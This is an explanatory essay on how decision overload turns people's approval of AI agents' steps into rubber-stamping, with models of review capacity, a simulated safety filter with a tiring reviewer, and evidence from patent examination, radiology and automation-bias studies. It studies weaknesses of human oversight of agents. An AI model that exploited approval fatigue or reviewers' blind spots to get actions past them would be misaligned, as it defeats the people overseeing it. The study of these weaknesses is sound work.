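# Decision overload and silent delegation to AI

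## What is silent delegation, and how does it differ from choosing to delegate?

Silent delegation is a transfer of real decision-making power that nobody expressly chose. The person formally in charge keeps the right to say yes or no, but she no longer examines what she is deciding, so in practice whoever or whatever prepared the choice makes it. Economists described this pattern in companies and governments decades ago. It can now also occur when people hand work to AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps and use tools such as files, programs or payments. Many of these agents stop to ask for permission as they work.

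A woman with a job and two children might use several such agents. At seven in the morning, one summarises her overnight email and archives whatever looks unimportant, while another fills in her usual coffee order for her to confirm. Before noon, her agents have booked a train, filed an expense claim, sent back a pair of shoes and drafted eleven replies. She is careful and has set them all to ask before each step, so she gets an approval request for every form, file move and message. She reads the first dozen requests, but by lunch she recognises the box and approves without reading. By evening she has approved about three hundred steps, which would have taken five hours to read at a minute each, and she could not say what many of them were.

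The woman is invented, but her errands match documented uses of AI agents. Google's help page *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* lists the morning email round and the pre-filled coffee order among its examples. In *How I’m Using AI Agents*, the journalist Jeremy Caplan (2026) recounts how agents booked train tickets for him. An executive coach in CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* got $250 back after her agent took over her returns. The three hundred approvals are based on programmers' work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about the company's coding agent, permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

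By mid-morning she has decision overload, which means the decisions put to her need more attention than she has. She responds with nominal approval, or rubber-stamping, which means she approves requests without examining them and would have done so whatever their content. A quick approval is not necessarily nominal. If she glances at the coffee order and sees the right coffee, she has examined it. Overload does not have to lead to rubber-stamping, since she could have refused everything she had no time to read, or told one agent to deal with the shoes and not come back until it was done. She did neither, so software she believed she was supervising decided a good part of her day.

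### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but often little real authority. The board may in turn follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

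Their model has a superior and a subordinate who must pick one project, or none, from several that look alike until somebody investigates. At least one would be very bad for her. With probability *E* the superior finds out what every project is worth, and with probability *e* the subordinate does. Finding out takes effort, and each chooses how much to spend. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests coincide. She accepts, because his proposal beats doing nothing and a project she picked blind might be a disaster. Before the cost of her effort, she can expect

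*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The subordinate gets his way whenever he is informed and she is not, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. This probability is a fair measure of his real authority, although he has no formal authority. She approves because it is her best option given what she doesn't know, not because she is lazy.

When the superior has more subordinates, she has to divide her attention among them. Each further unit of attention takes more effort than the last, so she learns less about each subordinate's projects and *E* falls. Each subordinate then expects to be overruled less often and has more reason to research his projects, so *e* rises. Both changes increase his real authority. The superior can still veto any project, but she knows enough to do so on fewer of them, and the subordinate who did the work decides the rest. Aghion and Tirole write that she "involuntarily endorses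 many suboptimal projects".

As a made-up example, suppose her favourite project is worth 100, *α* is 0.6, and the subordinate is informed 80% of the time. If she is informed about half of the projects, she can expect 74, and he decides 40% of the time. If overload means she is informed about only a tenth of them, she can expect about 53, and he decides 72% of the time. If he responds by becoming informed 90% of the time, she can expect about 59, and he decides 81% of the time.

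That partial recovery matters to the economists, who do not treat overload as simply bad. In their model the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded, because a boss with no time to interfere has made a believable promise not to. (She could promise to play golf instead, they remark, but nobody would believe her.)

Two of the assumptions fit the woman with the agents poorly. Software does not obviously work harder when its user overrules it less, so the compensating gain may never arrive. The other problem seems more serious. In the basic model, the subordinate's proposal never leaves the superior worse off than doing nothing. A footnote considers the case where it might, and there, if the subordinate can prove what he knows, the superior approves only once he has shown her that the proposal is not the harmful one. Blind approval is sensible in the basic model, but a request to run a command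 that could wipe a folder comes with no such proof, so approving it blindly can be a mistake.

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies this distinction to companies that take advice from AI systems. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

### How power passes unnoticed

People often delegate decisions on purpose, and they are mostly right to. A client who hires a lawyer may read almost none of what he files, but she knows she is handing over the drafting, and she chose who would do it. The lawyer must come back to her before settling the case, and she can dismiss him. Aghion and Tirole make the same distinction within firms. A superior may hold back on small matters to build a reputation for stepping in only on important ones, and this, they note, "is different from rubber-stamping".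 The superior, like the client, knows what she has given up. Silent delegation happens without that knowledge, and it comes about in at least three ways.

One is approving without reading, as the woman did from about the thirteenth request onward. She read about as little as the lawyer's client, but the client had arranged for a competent person to do the reading. No one read these requests, though anyone who looks at the log of her three hundred approvals, perhaps including the woman herself, could get the impression that she did.

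Another way to delegate silently is not to take part. A member of an association who never votes leaves its decisions to those who turn up and to whoever drafted the motions. Aghion and Tirole offer a reason for this. When several owners share the return from a project, each bears the full cost of checking it but receives only a fraction of the benefit, so under ordinary assumptions about cost they check less in total than a single owner would. Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), bodies run by rules in blockchain software whose token holders vote on proposals, are an extreme case. A member who has missed forty votes never settled who should decide in her place. A patient under anaesthetic also takes no part in her operation, but she agreed beforehand to be absent while a named surgeon operated for a stated purpose.

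People can also hand over power through a standing permission that nobody revisits. A standing permission is a rule set once that allows a whole class of later actions without asking again. Institutions already work by approving rules rather than every single act, as *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out, and when the person who sets a rule understands its scope, the delegation is open. The problem arises when the rule allows more than that person supposed. A programmer may let her agent run any command that begins with "python", thinking the rule is narrow. Anthropic describes such rules as essentially equivalent to allowing any command, because a Python program can do nearly anything the machine can. A rule can also stay in force after circumstances change. A doctor's repeat prescription, by contrast, names a drug and a dose and eventually runs out, so somebody has to decide whether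 the patient still needs it.

These routes reinforce one another. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a ChatGPT user who keeps his project notes in another program says he approves the same kind of update every time and asks for a setting that would always allow it. His request is reasonable, and he wants the setting to be visible and easy to revoke, but he may never look at it again once it is on.

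### Two questions to ask of any approval

A person had real authority over a decision, and not just nominal authority, if she would have noticed a reason to object and her objection would have changed the outcome. This is true however little time she spent on the decision.

The coffee order passes the test because she would have noticed the wrong drink and could have stopped the order with one tap. Her two-hundredth approval fails because she was not reading, so nothing in the request could have prompted her to refuse, even though a refusal would have worked. A small token holder in a DAO may fail because her refusal has no effect. She reads the proposal, finds it bad and votes against it, but it is adopted anyway because her vote is too small to change the result. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a similar but somewhat stricter standard, under which approval has substance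 only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks and actually override the recommendation.

When someone delegates openly, the test applies to the choice of delegate. A lawyer's client would not spot a badly drafted clause, but she keeps control of the decision she actually made, which was to hire the lawyer, if she could replace the lawyer and would notice a reason to. Delegation alone is therefore not a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about whole societies, where people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. It is harder to say what would also make such an arrangement consensual.

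Noticing is the part people most easily miss, and researchers have named two of the reasons. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, instead of checking independently. In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), the technology writer M.G. Siegler, whose agents now run his inbox, expects "my AI agent didn't flag this for me" to become a stock excuse. Approval fatigue is the decline in care that comes from answering many similar requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) attributes it to people being expected to oversee agents while trying to get their own work done.

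### Why a high approval rate proves little

The woman's log contains three hundred approvals and no refusals. If all the steps were sound, the log would be the same even if she had checked each one carefully.

Two measures are easy to confuse here. The approval rate is the share of all requests that a reviewer approves, whether or not they were sound. The detection rate is the share of bad requests that she stops. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and ten of them are bad. One reviewer stops those ten and approves the rest. Another refuses ten harmless requests by accident and lets every bad one through. Both have an approval rate of 99%. The detection rate is 100% for the careful reviewer and zero for the other. In general, if a share *p* of requests is bad, a reviewer stops a share *d* of the bad ones and wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good ones, then

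approval rate = 1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*f*.

When *p* is tiny, *d* hardly moves the total. The approval rate then mostly records how good the requests were.

Counting refusals can also mislead, as Aghion and Tirole noticed when they considered using overrulings to measure who really runs a firm. Subordinates don't propose projects they know will be rejected. A superior who never says no may therefore be paying no attention, or she may be so well informed that nobody proposes anything she would reject.

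Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend planting known-bad outputs among those awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. They warn that review can become a formality long before any visible failure gets through, so an organisation that waits for an accident learns of the problem late.

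Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. The company reads this as a sign that many click by reflex, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention. An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request, and 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. The testers may have been careless because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check. The figure is a rough guide to how people guard their own machines, but it does measure whether they notice a dangerous command.

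## What happens to review when decisions outnumber the hours available?

The woman with the agents would have needed five hours to read her three hundred requests. Even a far more conscientious person could not have read them all properly in one hour.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper about patent offices, courts and journals that receive floods of AI-assisted submissions, writes this limit as an inequality. If *V* decisions arrive in a period, each needs *L* minutes of proper review, and the reviewers have *C* minutes, they can review everything only if

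*VL* ≤ *C*.

When *VL* exceeds *C*, the coverage ratio *C*/(*VL*) falls below one. Reviewers must then skip some decisions or read each one less carefully, and either way their detection rate falls. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) uses the inverse of this ratio, which it calls "verification pressure", and assumes that checking becomes selective once this pressure exceeds one.

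### One reviewer, 400 decisions

Suppose AI agents prepare 400 decisions a day for a reviewer to approve or refuse. Each takes three minutes to review, and she has two hours. Reviewing them all would take twenty hours, so her coverage ratio is 0.1. Suppose also that 2% of the decisions, or eight a day, are wrong.

How many she catches depends on how fast she finds an error when there is one. A common assumption is that in every minute of looking she has the same chance of spotting an error she has not yet spotted. After *r* minutes her chance of having found it is then

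1 − e^(−*kr*),

where *k* measures her skill at checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, traces this curve to the search theory that Koopman published in 1946. If three minutes give her an 80% chance, *k* is about 0.54 per minute. Her first minute finds 42% of errors, her second another 24% and her third another 14%.

She could pick 40 decisions at random and review them in full. They would contain 0.8 errors on average, and she would catch about 0.64. Or she could spend 18 seconds on each of the 400 decisions, which contain eight errors. She would have a 15% chance of spotting each error and would catch about 1.2 on average. Skimming catches more because the first few seconds spent on a decision raise her chance of spotting an error more than the last few do. She still misses almost seven of the eight errors, but as long as the decisions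 all look alike, no other way of dividing her two hours does better.

A reviewer catches many more errors when a sorter selects the decisions most likely to contain them. If the sorter gives her 40 decisions that include six of the eight errors, and she reviews them all fully, she catches an average of 4.8. Sorting is an obvious remedy, but it shifts some of her real authority to whoever built the sorter, because she cannot catch the two errors it left out.

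The figure for skimming depends heavily on the assumption that she starts checking the instant a decision appears. In practice, she first has to open the file and work out what it is about. If that takes ten seconds, she has eight seconds left to check each decision and catches about 0.55 errors, while full review of random decisions with the same delay catches about 0.61. Her best plan would then be to check about 130 decisions for 45 seconds each, which would catch nearly 0.9 errors.

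The detection curve is an assumption too. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks in other uses. The reviewer may also be unable to find some errors however long she looks, for instance because the request leaves out the fact that would expose them.

Software can take over part of the checking. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), a paper on how AI changes the demand for labour, assumes machines can do a share *m* of checking at any volume. The share of outputs checked is then *m* + (1 − *m*)*C*/(*VL*), up to a maximum of one. If automatic tests could do a fifth of our reviewer's checking, the share checked would rise from 10% to 28%. The part checked by a human would still shrink with every new decision.

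### What patent examiners did with less time

There is good evidence from the US patent office that people approve more when they have less time. Examiners there spend about nineteen hours on an average application, and certain promotions each cut the time they are allowed by 10 to 15%. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) followed individual examiners through these promotions, using data on more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

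As their time shrank, the examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take the most work. From the lowest to the highest examiner grade in the comparison, the time allowance fell by roughly half and grant rates rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Inventors granted an American patent after an examiner's promotion were less likely to win one in Europe or Japan, where the offices spend more on each application.

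A promotion changes more than an examiner's schedule. Some promotions and pay rises don't change examination time, which helped Frakes and Wasserman separate the effect of time from the other effects of promotion. They also controlled for experience.

The change goes in this direction because American law requires an examiner to grant a patent unless she can state a reason to refuse it, so every search she cuts short favours the applicant. A permission prompt from an AI agent works in much the same way, since the user can approve with a click but needs a reason to refuse.

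### The errors nobody counts

If a share *p* of *V* decisions is wrong and reviewers catch a share *d* of those errors, they find *Vpd* errors and miss *Vp*(1 − *d*). The reviewer who reads 40 random decisions in full catches, on average, 0.64 of the day's eight errors and misses 7.36.

If the volume doubles to 800 decisions and she still has two hours, she reads 40 and catches 0.64 errors, as before, but the number she misses rises from 7.36 to 15.36. Her manager sees the same number of caught errors across twice as many approvals and could easily conclude that quality has improved.

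An ordinary log shows only 800 completed reviews. If it also recorded which 40 decisions the reviewer had actually read, the manager could avoid this mistake. The manager could see that she had rejected 1.6% of them and estimate how many bad decisions were among the other 760. Naito adds that overloaded reviewers may start to judge submissions by the applicant's reputation or affiliation, which hurts applicants who have neither.

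Naito argues in an earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), that this blindness also removes the pressure to slow down. Institutions correct themselves in response to errors they find. If they find few, the rest accumulate until a lawsuit or an accident exposes many at once, and the reaction is sudden and severe. This seems plausible for a flawed contract that nobody rereads until there is a dispute, but much less so for a wrong refund, because the customer will complain within days. Naito assumes the sudden reaction and does not estimate it from data.

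More accurate AI would lower *p*, but it may also raise *V*. Naito imagines a drug regulator that receives 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves one in a thousand, so it approves one harmful drug a year. If AI multiplies the applications by a hundred and better screening cuts the error rate to one in ten thousand, the regulator approves ten harmful drugs a year. The number rises only because volume grows faster than accuracy. The example also leaves out the good drugs, of which there would presumably be far more.

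Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Reid and colleagues point out that the activity people must oversee also compounds with the number of agents in a system. If the review load grows by 30% a year and capacity otherwise stays flat, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. Naito calls the capacity inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the figures in this example are not forecasts.

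### Why a busy reviewer checks less

The inequality might suggest that review works normally until the load reaches capacity. In fact delays build up earlier, because work does not arrive evenly. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team as a single queue. Tasks arrive at random at an average rate *λ*, each takes an average of *m* hours of human attention, and the team supplies *C* hours of attention per hour. The team is busy for a fraction *ρ* = *λm*/*C* of the time, which is the load-to-capacity ratio *VL*/*C* again. A new task waits on average

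*W* = [*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)] × [(1 + *c*²)/2] × [*m*/*C*]

before anyone starts on it.

The first factor measures congestion. It equals 1 when the team is busy half the time, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. The second measures how much tasks differ in length. In it, *c*² is the variance of task times divided by the square of their mean. A few very long tasks raise this factor a lot, since everything behind them has to wait. The last factor is the average time one task occupies the team.

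AI drafts can move these factors in opposite directions. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's illustrations, a task done by hand takes about an hour. With an AI draft it takes half an hour of review, but in 15% of cases a missed error creates extra work later. The average time per task falls to 0.85 hours, while *c*² rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the team has time to spare, and the formula gives a wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI drafts. If nine tasks arrive every ten hours, a team working by hand is nearly swamped, and AI drafts shorten the wait from about five hours to about three.

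Once *ρ* reaches one, the queue grows without limit. If the reviewer with 400 decisions spends three minutes on each, her *ρ* is 10, so she has to cut something. Bartolucci and Vivo work out what a rational reviewer would cut.

She glances at a draft and estimates the probability *π* that it contains an error. An error that escapes costs *K*. A minute of her time costs *θ*, because every other task in the queue waits while she reads. She chooses the review time *r* that makes

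*θr* + *Kπ*e^(−*kr*)

as small as possible. The first term is the cost of checking and the second is the expected cost of an error she misses. She should stop when one more minute would save less than it costs, which gives

*r* = (1/*k*) ln(*kKπ*/*θ*)

for any draft whose risk exceeds *θ*/(*kK*). Drafts below that threshold get no review at all.

A longer queue raises *θ*, so the reviewer skips more drafts and spends less time on the rest. Suppose her *k* is still 0.54, each missed error leads to 200 minutes of lost work, and nobody is waiting, so a minute of her time is worth just a minute of work. She reviews every draft with a risk above 0.9%, spending 1.4 minutes on a draft with a 2% risk and 4.4 minutes on one with a 10% risk. If a queue then triples the value of her time, the threshold rises to 2.8%. She approves the 2% draft without reading it and spends only 2.4 minutes on the 10%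 draft.

The cost *θ* depends on how much she checks, since checking lengthens the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore look for a value of *θ* consistent with the amount of checking it produces. In an example with illustrative parameters, they make risky drafts more common but keep the arrival rate fixed. Risky drafts need more checking and create more rework, so the queue lengthens and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer now passes drafts that she thinks have a 30% chance of being wrong, even though more drafts are wrong than before. This happens without any laziness or misplaced trust in the AI on her part.

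Lijo reaches the same rule for a worker who has no queue behind her. She stops checking a draft when the remaining risk has fallen to the threshold. If she judges the AI's error rate correctly, a better AI therefore saves her checking time but does not reduce the errors she lets through, until the AI is so good that she stops checking altogether. This exact result failed when Lijo replaced the exponential curve with other detection curves. With those curves, Lijo found only that people who trust an AI too much work no slower and let through at least as many errors.

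The reviewer in these models considers all the harm an error causes, but a real reviewer may not, because the harm often falls on a customer or another department. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers whose incentives differ from their institution's. It finds that some rationally delegate too much and check too little, and that arbitrarily small differences in checking ability can lead to sharply different behaviour.

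People may not adjust to queues as the theory recommends. Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, had already derived a similar rule for services such as medical diagnosis, in which fewer cases justify another test as the queue grows. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* reports a laboratory test of such rules, in which participants reacted too weakly to the queue. They stopped testing too soon when things were quiet and continued too long when things were busy, so accuracy was lower and congestion costs were higher than necessary. Real reviewers under pressure may therefore check more than Bartolucci and Vivo predict, which would lengthen delays. An approval prompt is a different task, though, and clicking "approve" to avoid checking is much easier than guessing at a diagnosis.

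### A reviewer who tires

So far the reviewer's skill *k* has stayed the same from the first decision to the last. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption and asks how many of an AI agent's actions a safety filter should refer to a human.

Turan assembled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 83 of them as needing approval or an outright block. A language model gave the less clear-cut actions a risk score. The filter allows actions with low scores and refers the rest to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability after *ℓ* reviews is

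reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *N*)).

Here *N* is the number of reviews she can do before she tires. With *N* = 25, she is perfect for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points with each further review until she reaches 20% at the 65th and stays there.

A dangerous action can get through either because the filter allows it or because the reviewer is too tired to stop it. Referring more actions to the reviewer reduces the filter's misses but makes the reviewer more tired. Turan varied the share of actions referred and looked for the safest setting.

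| Reviews before tiring (*N*) | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three reviewers, referring every action is worse than letting the filter decide some alone. With *N* = 25, the safest setting sends the human 80 of the 125 actions. Sending her the other 45 raises the share of dangerous actions that get through from 42% to 57%.

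Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the result depends on it. A reviewer who never tired would do best if every action were referred to her, because she would miss nothing. Psychologists have documented that vigilance declines over long tasks, but they have not shown that it falls by two points per review or levels off at 20%. The percentages in the table also reflect a weak filter and unusually hard cases. Turan defends the shape of the curve but not its level, and notes that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh.

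The order in which the reviewer sees the actions also matters. In this simulation, even an exhausted reviewer stops a fifth of the dangerous actions she sees, while any that the filter allows without referring them to her go ahead. An extra referral can therefore do harm only by tiring her before a dangerous action arrives. If she could see the riskiest actions first, sending her the rest afterwards would never make things worse. But an agent usually needs answers as it works, so she seldom gets to choose the order.

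Turan credits the main ideas to earlier research on "learning to defer", which trains AI systems to decide when to hand a case to a human. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) added limits on how many cases each expert can take and tested the method on fraud detection. It treated each expert's error rates as fixed, regardless of how many cases the expert had already handled.

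Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, made the human's accuracy depend on her workload. Their system considers how many cases she has already handled before sending her another. On image-classification tasks, it beat methods that assume people stay equally reliable all day. Their human is also simulated, but unlike Turan's, she improves over her first few cases before declining. If real reviewers behave like that, a filter that hardly ever refers anything to them would also have a drawback, because they would face the rare dangerous action without having warmed up.

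## How well do people catch the mistakes of automated systems?

Turan had to assume how quickly a reviewer tires, but psychologists have measured how attention declines since the Second World War. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to study why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar. In his experiments, people watched or listened for brief, occasional signals, and after about half an hour they detected fewer of them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance helped Mackworth's watchers, but urging them to pay attention did not.

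Researchers still disagree about what declines. A watcher may get worse at telling signals from everything else, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. She may see as well as before but want stronger evidence before she reports anything, which they call a stricter criterion. Or she may stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate point out that this last possibility is hard to distinguish from the other two in the data, because researchers record only that she reported less.

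### When a machine is watching too

Mackworth's watchers worked without help, but many reviewers today work with a machine that has already checked the material, which exposes them to automation bias. Psychologists call it an error of omission when a person misses a problem that the machine failed to flag, and an error of commission when a person follows the machine's wrong advice, even when other information in plain view contradicts it.

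*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment on how well people catch an automated aid's mistakes. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, steering with a joystick while they watched some gauges and a map. Over eight flights, 100 events required them to press a button. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it missed six events and gave wrong instructions on another six. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

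On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of them (3%). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

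Yet the students with the aid did better overall, averaging 88.7 correct responses compared with 83.7 for the group without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses than the other group on the 88 events the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the twelve it got wrong. If people reacted to the aid in the same way whatever its error rate, it would raise total accuracy as long as it failed on fewer than about a fifth of events. Keeping it would be sensible unless the events it gets wrong are the ones where a mistake would cause a crash.

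Skitka then tested several remedies on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did displaying "Verify" with every instruction or telling students that they must check. Students who were taught about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. This teaching had no effect on omissions, perhaps because people can check an instruction they are given but have no cue to look for an unannounced event.

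Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain both kinds of error by how people divide their attention. When people have several tasks, they give less attention to the one a machine seems to be handling well. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people managed three flight tasks at once, one of them automated. They caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring the automation was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

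People can also fail to pay attention when they should be checking. Someone who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked without taking in what it showed. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and practice did not eliminate it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent automation bias. Skitka's lesson on the two errors is a partial exception. It cut commission errors by a third, but the students who received it still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

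### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

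*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether professionals at work miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Over nine months, 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without were slipped into a hospital's normal screening. With these added, about 1% of cases contained cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session of about three hours and missed 12%. The setting also changed, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But the radiologists probably tried at least as hard with apparently real patients as in an obvious experiment, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain why they missed more during normal screening.

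When targets are rare, the main change seems to be in people's criterion, meaning how readily they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that studies with weak results went unpublished and that the average is too high.

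Some of this reluctance is rational. Suppose a share *p* of cases is bad, a false alarm costs *F* and a missed error costs *K*. The reviewer should object only if the evidence in front of her is at least

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*F*/*K*)

times as likely to come from a bad case as from a good one. If half the cases are bad and the two costs are equal, this threshold is 1. If only 1% are bad, it is 99. She would then be right to let doubtful cases through unless a miss were far more costly than a false alarm. With cancer it is, which is why a habit that serves people well elsewhere does harm in screening.

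Reluctance may not fully explain the radiologists' extra misses. Under the usual bell-curve model of such judgements, a stricter criterion that raised misses from 12% to 30% would also have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. The radiologists may therefore also have searched less thoroughly, although 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

This matters for anyone who checks automated systems, because errors become rarer as the systems improve. At the radiologists' miss rates, people reviewing 1,000 outputs would miss 60 of 500 errors (12%) if half the outputs were bad, and three of ten (30%) if 1% were bad. The better system is still much safer, but its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. A manager who had tested them on a sample that was half bad would expect them to miss only about one of those ten errors. Anthropic's test of its permission prompts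 partly avoided this problem by hiding the dangerous command among ordinary requests.

Wolfe's group tried seven remedies for this effect, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find the rare ones, but this also led to more false alarms.

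Still, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in criterion when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. Most people who approve requests at work don't get this feedback, so experiments that provide it may exaggerate how reluctant real reviewers become.

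### What happens when researchers plant wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a grade for each. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results.

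| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. Accepting one of the AI's wrong suggestions was an error of commission, because the image on the screen could have shown the radiologist that it was wrong. The percentages are a poor guide to hospital practice, though, since the researchers made up the AI's suggestions and a real product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably not stay in use for long. A wrong grade also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer.

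Another experiment tracked radiologists' eyes as they read mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave a case the all-clear. The readers also looked at these images less. Skitka's students made the same kind of omission error, and the result supports the view that people give less attention to whatever a machine appears to have covered.

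Experience gave better protection in some other studies. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans where the AI had marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), misleading estimates nearly halved junior radiology residents' accuracy on malignant cases, while advanced residents' accuracy held steady. The experts in the aneurysm study may have done better than those in Dratsch's because a marked blood vessel is a specific claim that a specialist can inspect and reject. Grading suspicion on a scale leaves more room for doubt,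 and a suggestion can sway a reader who is unsure.

Readers may also cope better with an AI's natural mistakes than with planted ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI's displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. Only 12 observations met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, and improvements outnumbered losses. Pathologists didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have made some of the same mistakes unaided.

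### Checking what a language model writes

Language models can give wrong advice in confident, readable prose. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate.

Doctors trained in the use of AI can still be misled by its errors. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, summarised in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians with 20 hours of such training worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT if they wished, and about 70% did. The researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions given to one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group given error-free suggestions. The physicians were under no outside pressure to use the advice, so compulsion cannot explain the result. The trial did not compare trained doctors with untrained ones, so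 the training may have prevented even larger losses.

The evidence that explanations help people catch a system's mistakes is discouraging. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and pictures showing what the AI had relied on did not remove the effect. In a study by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

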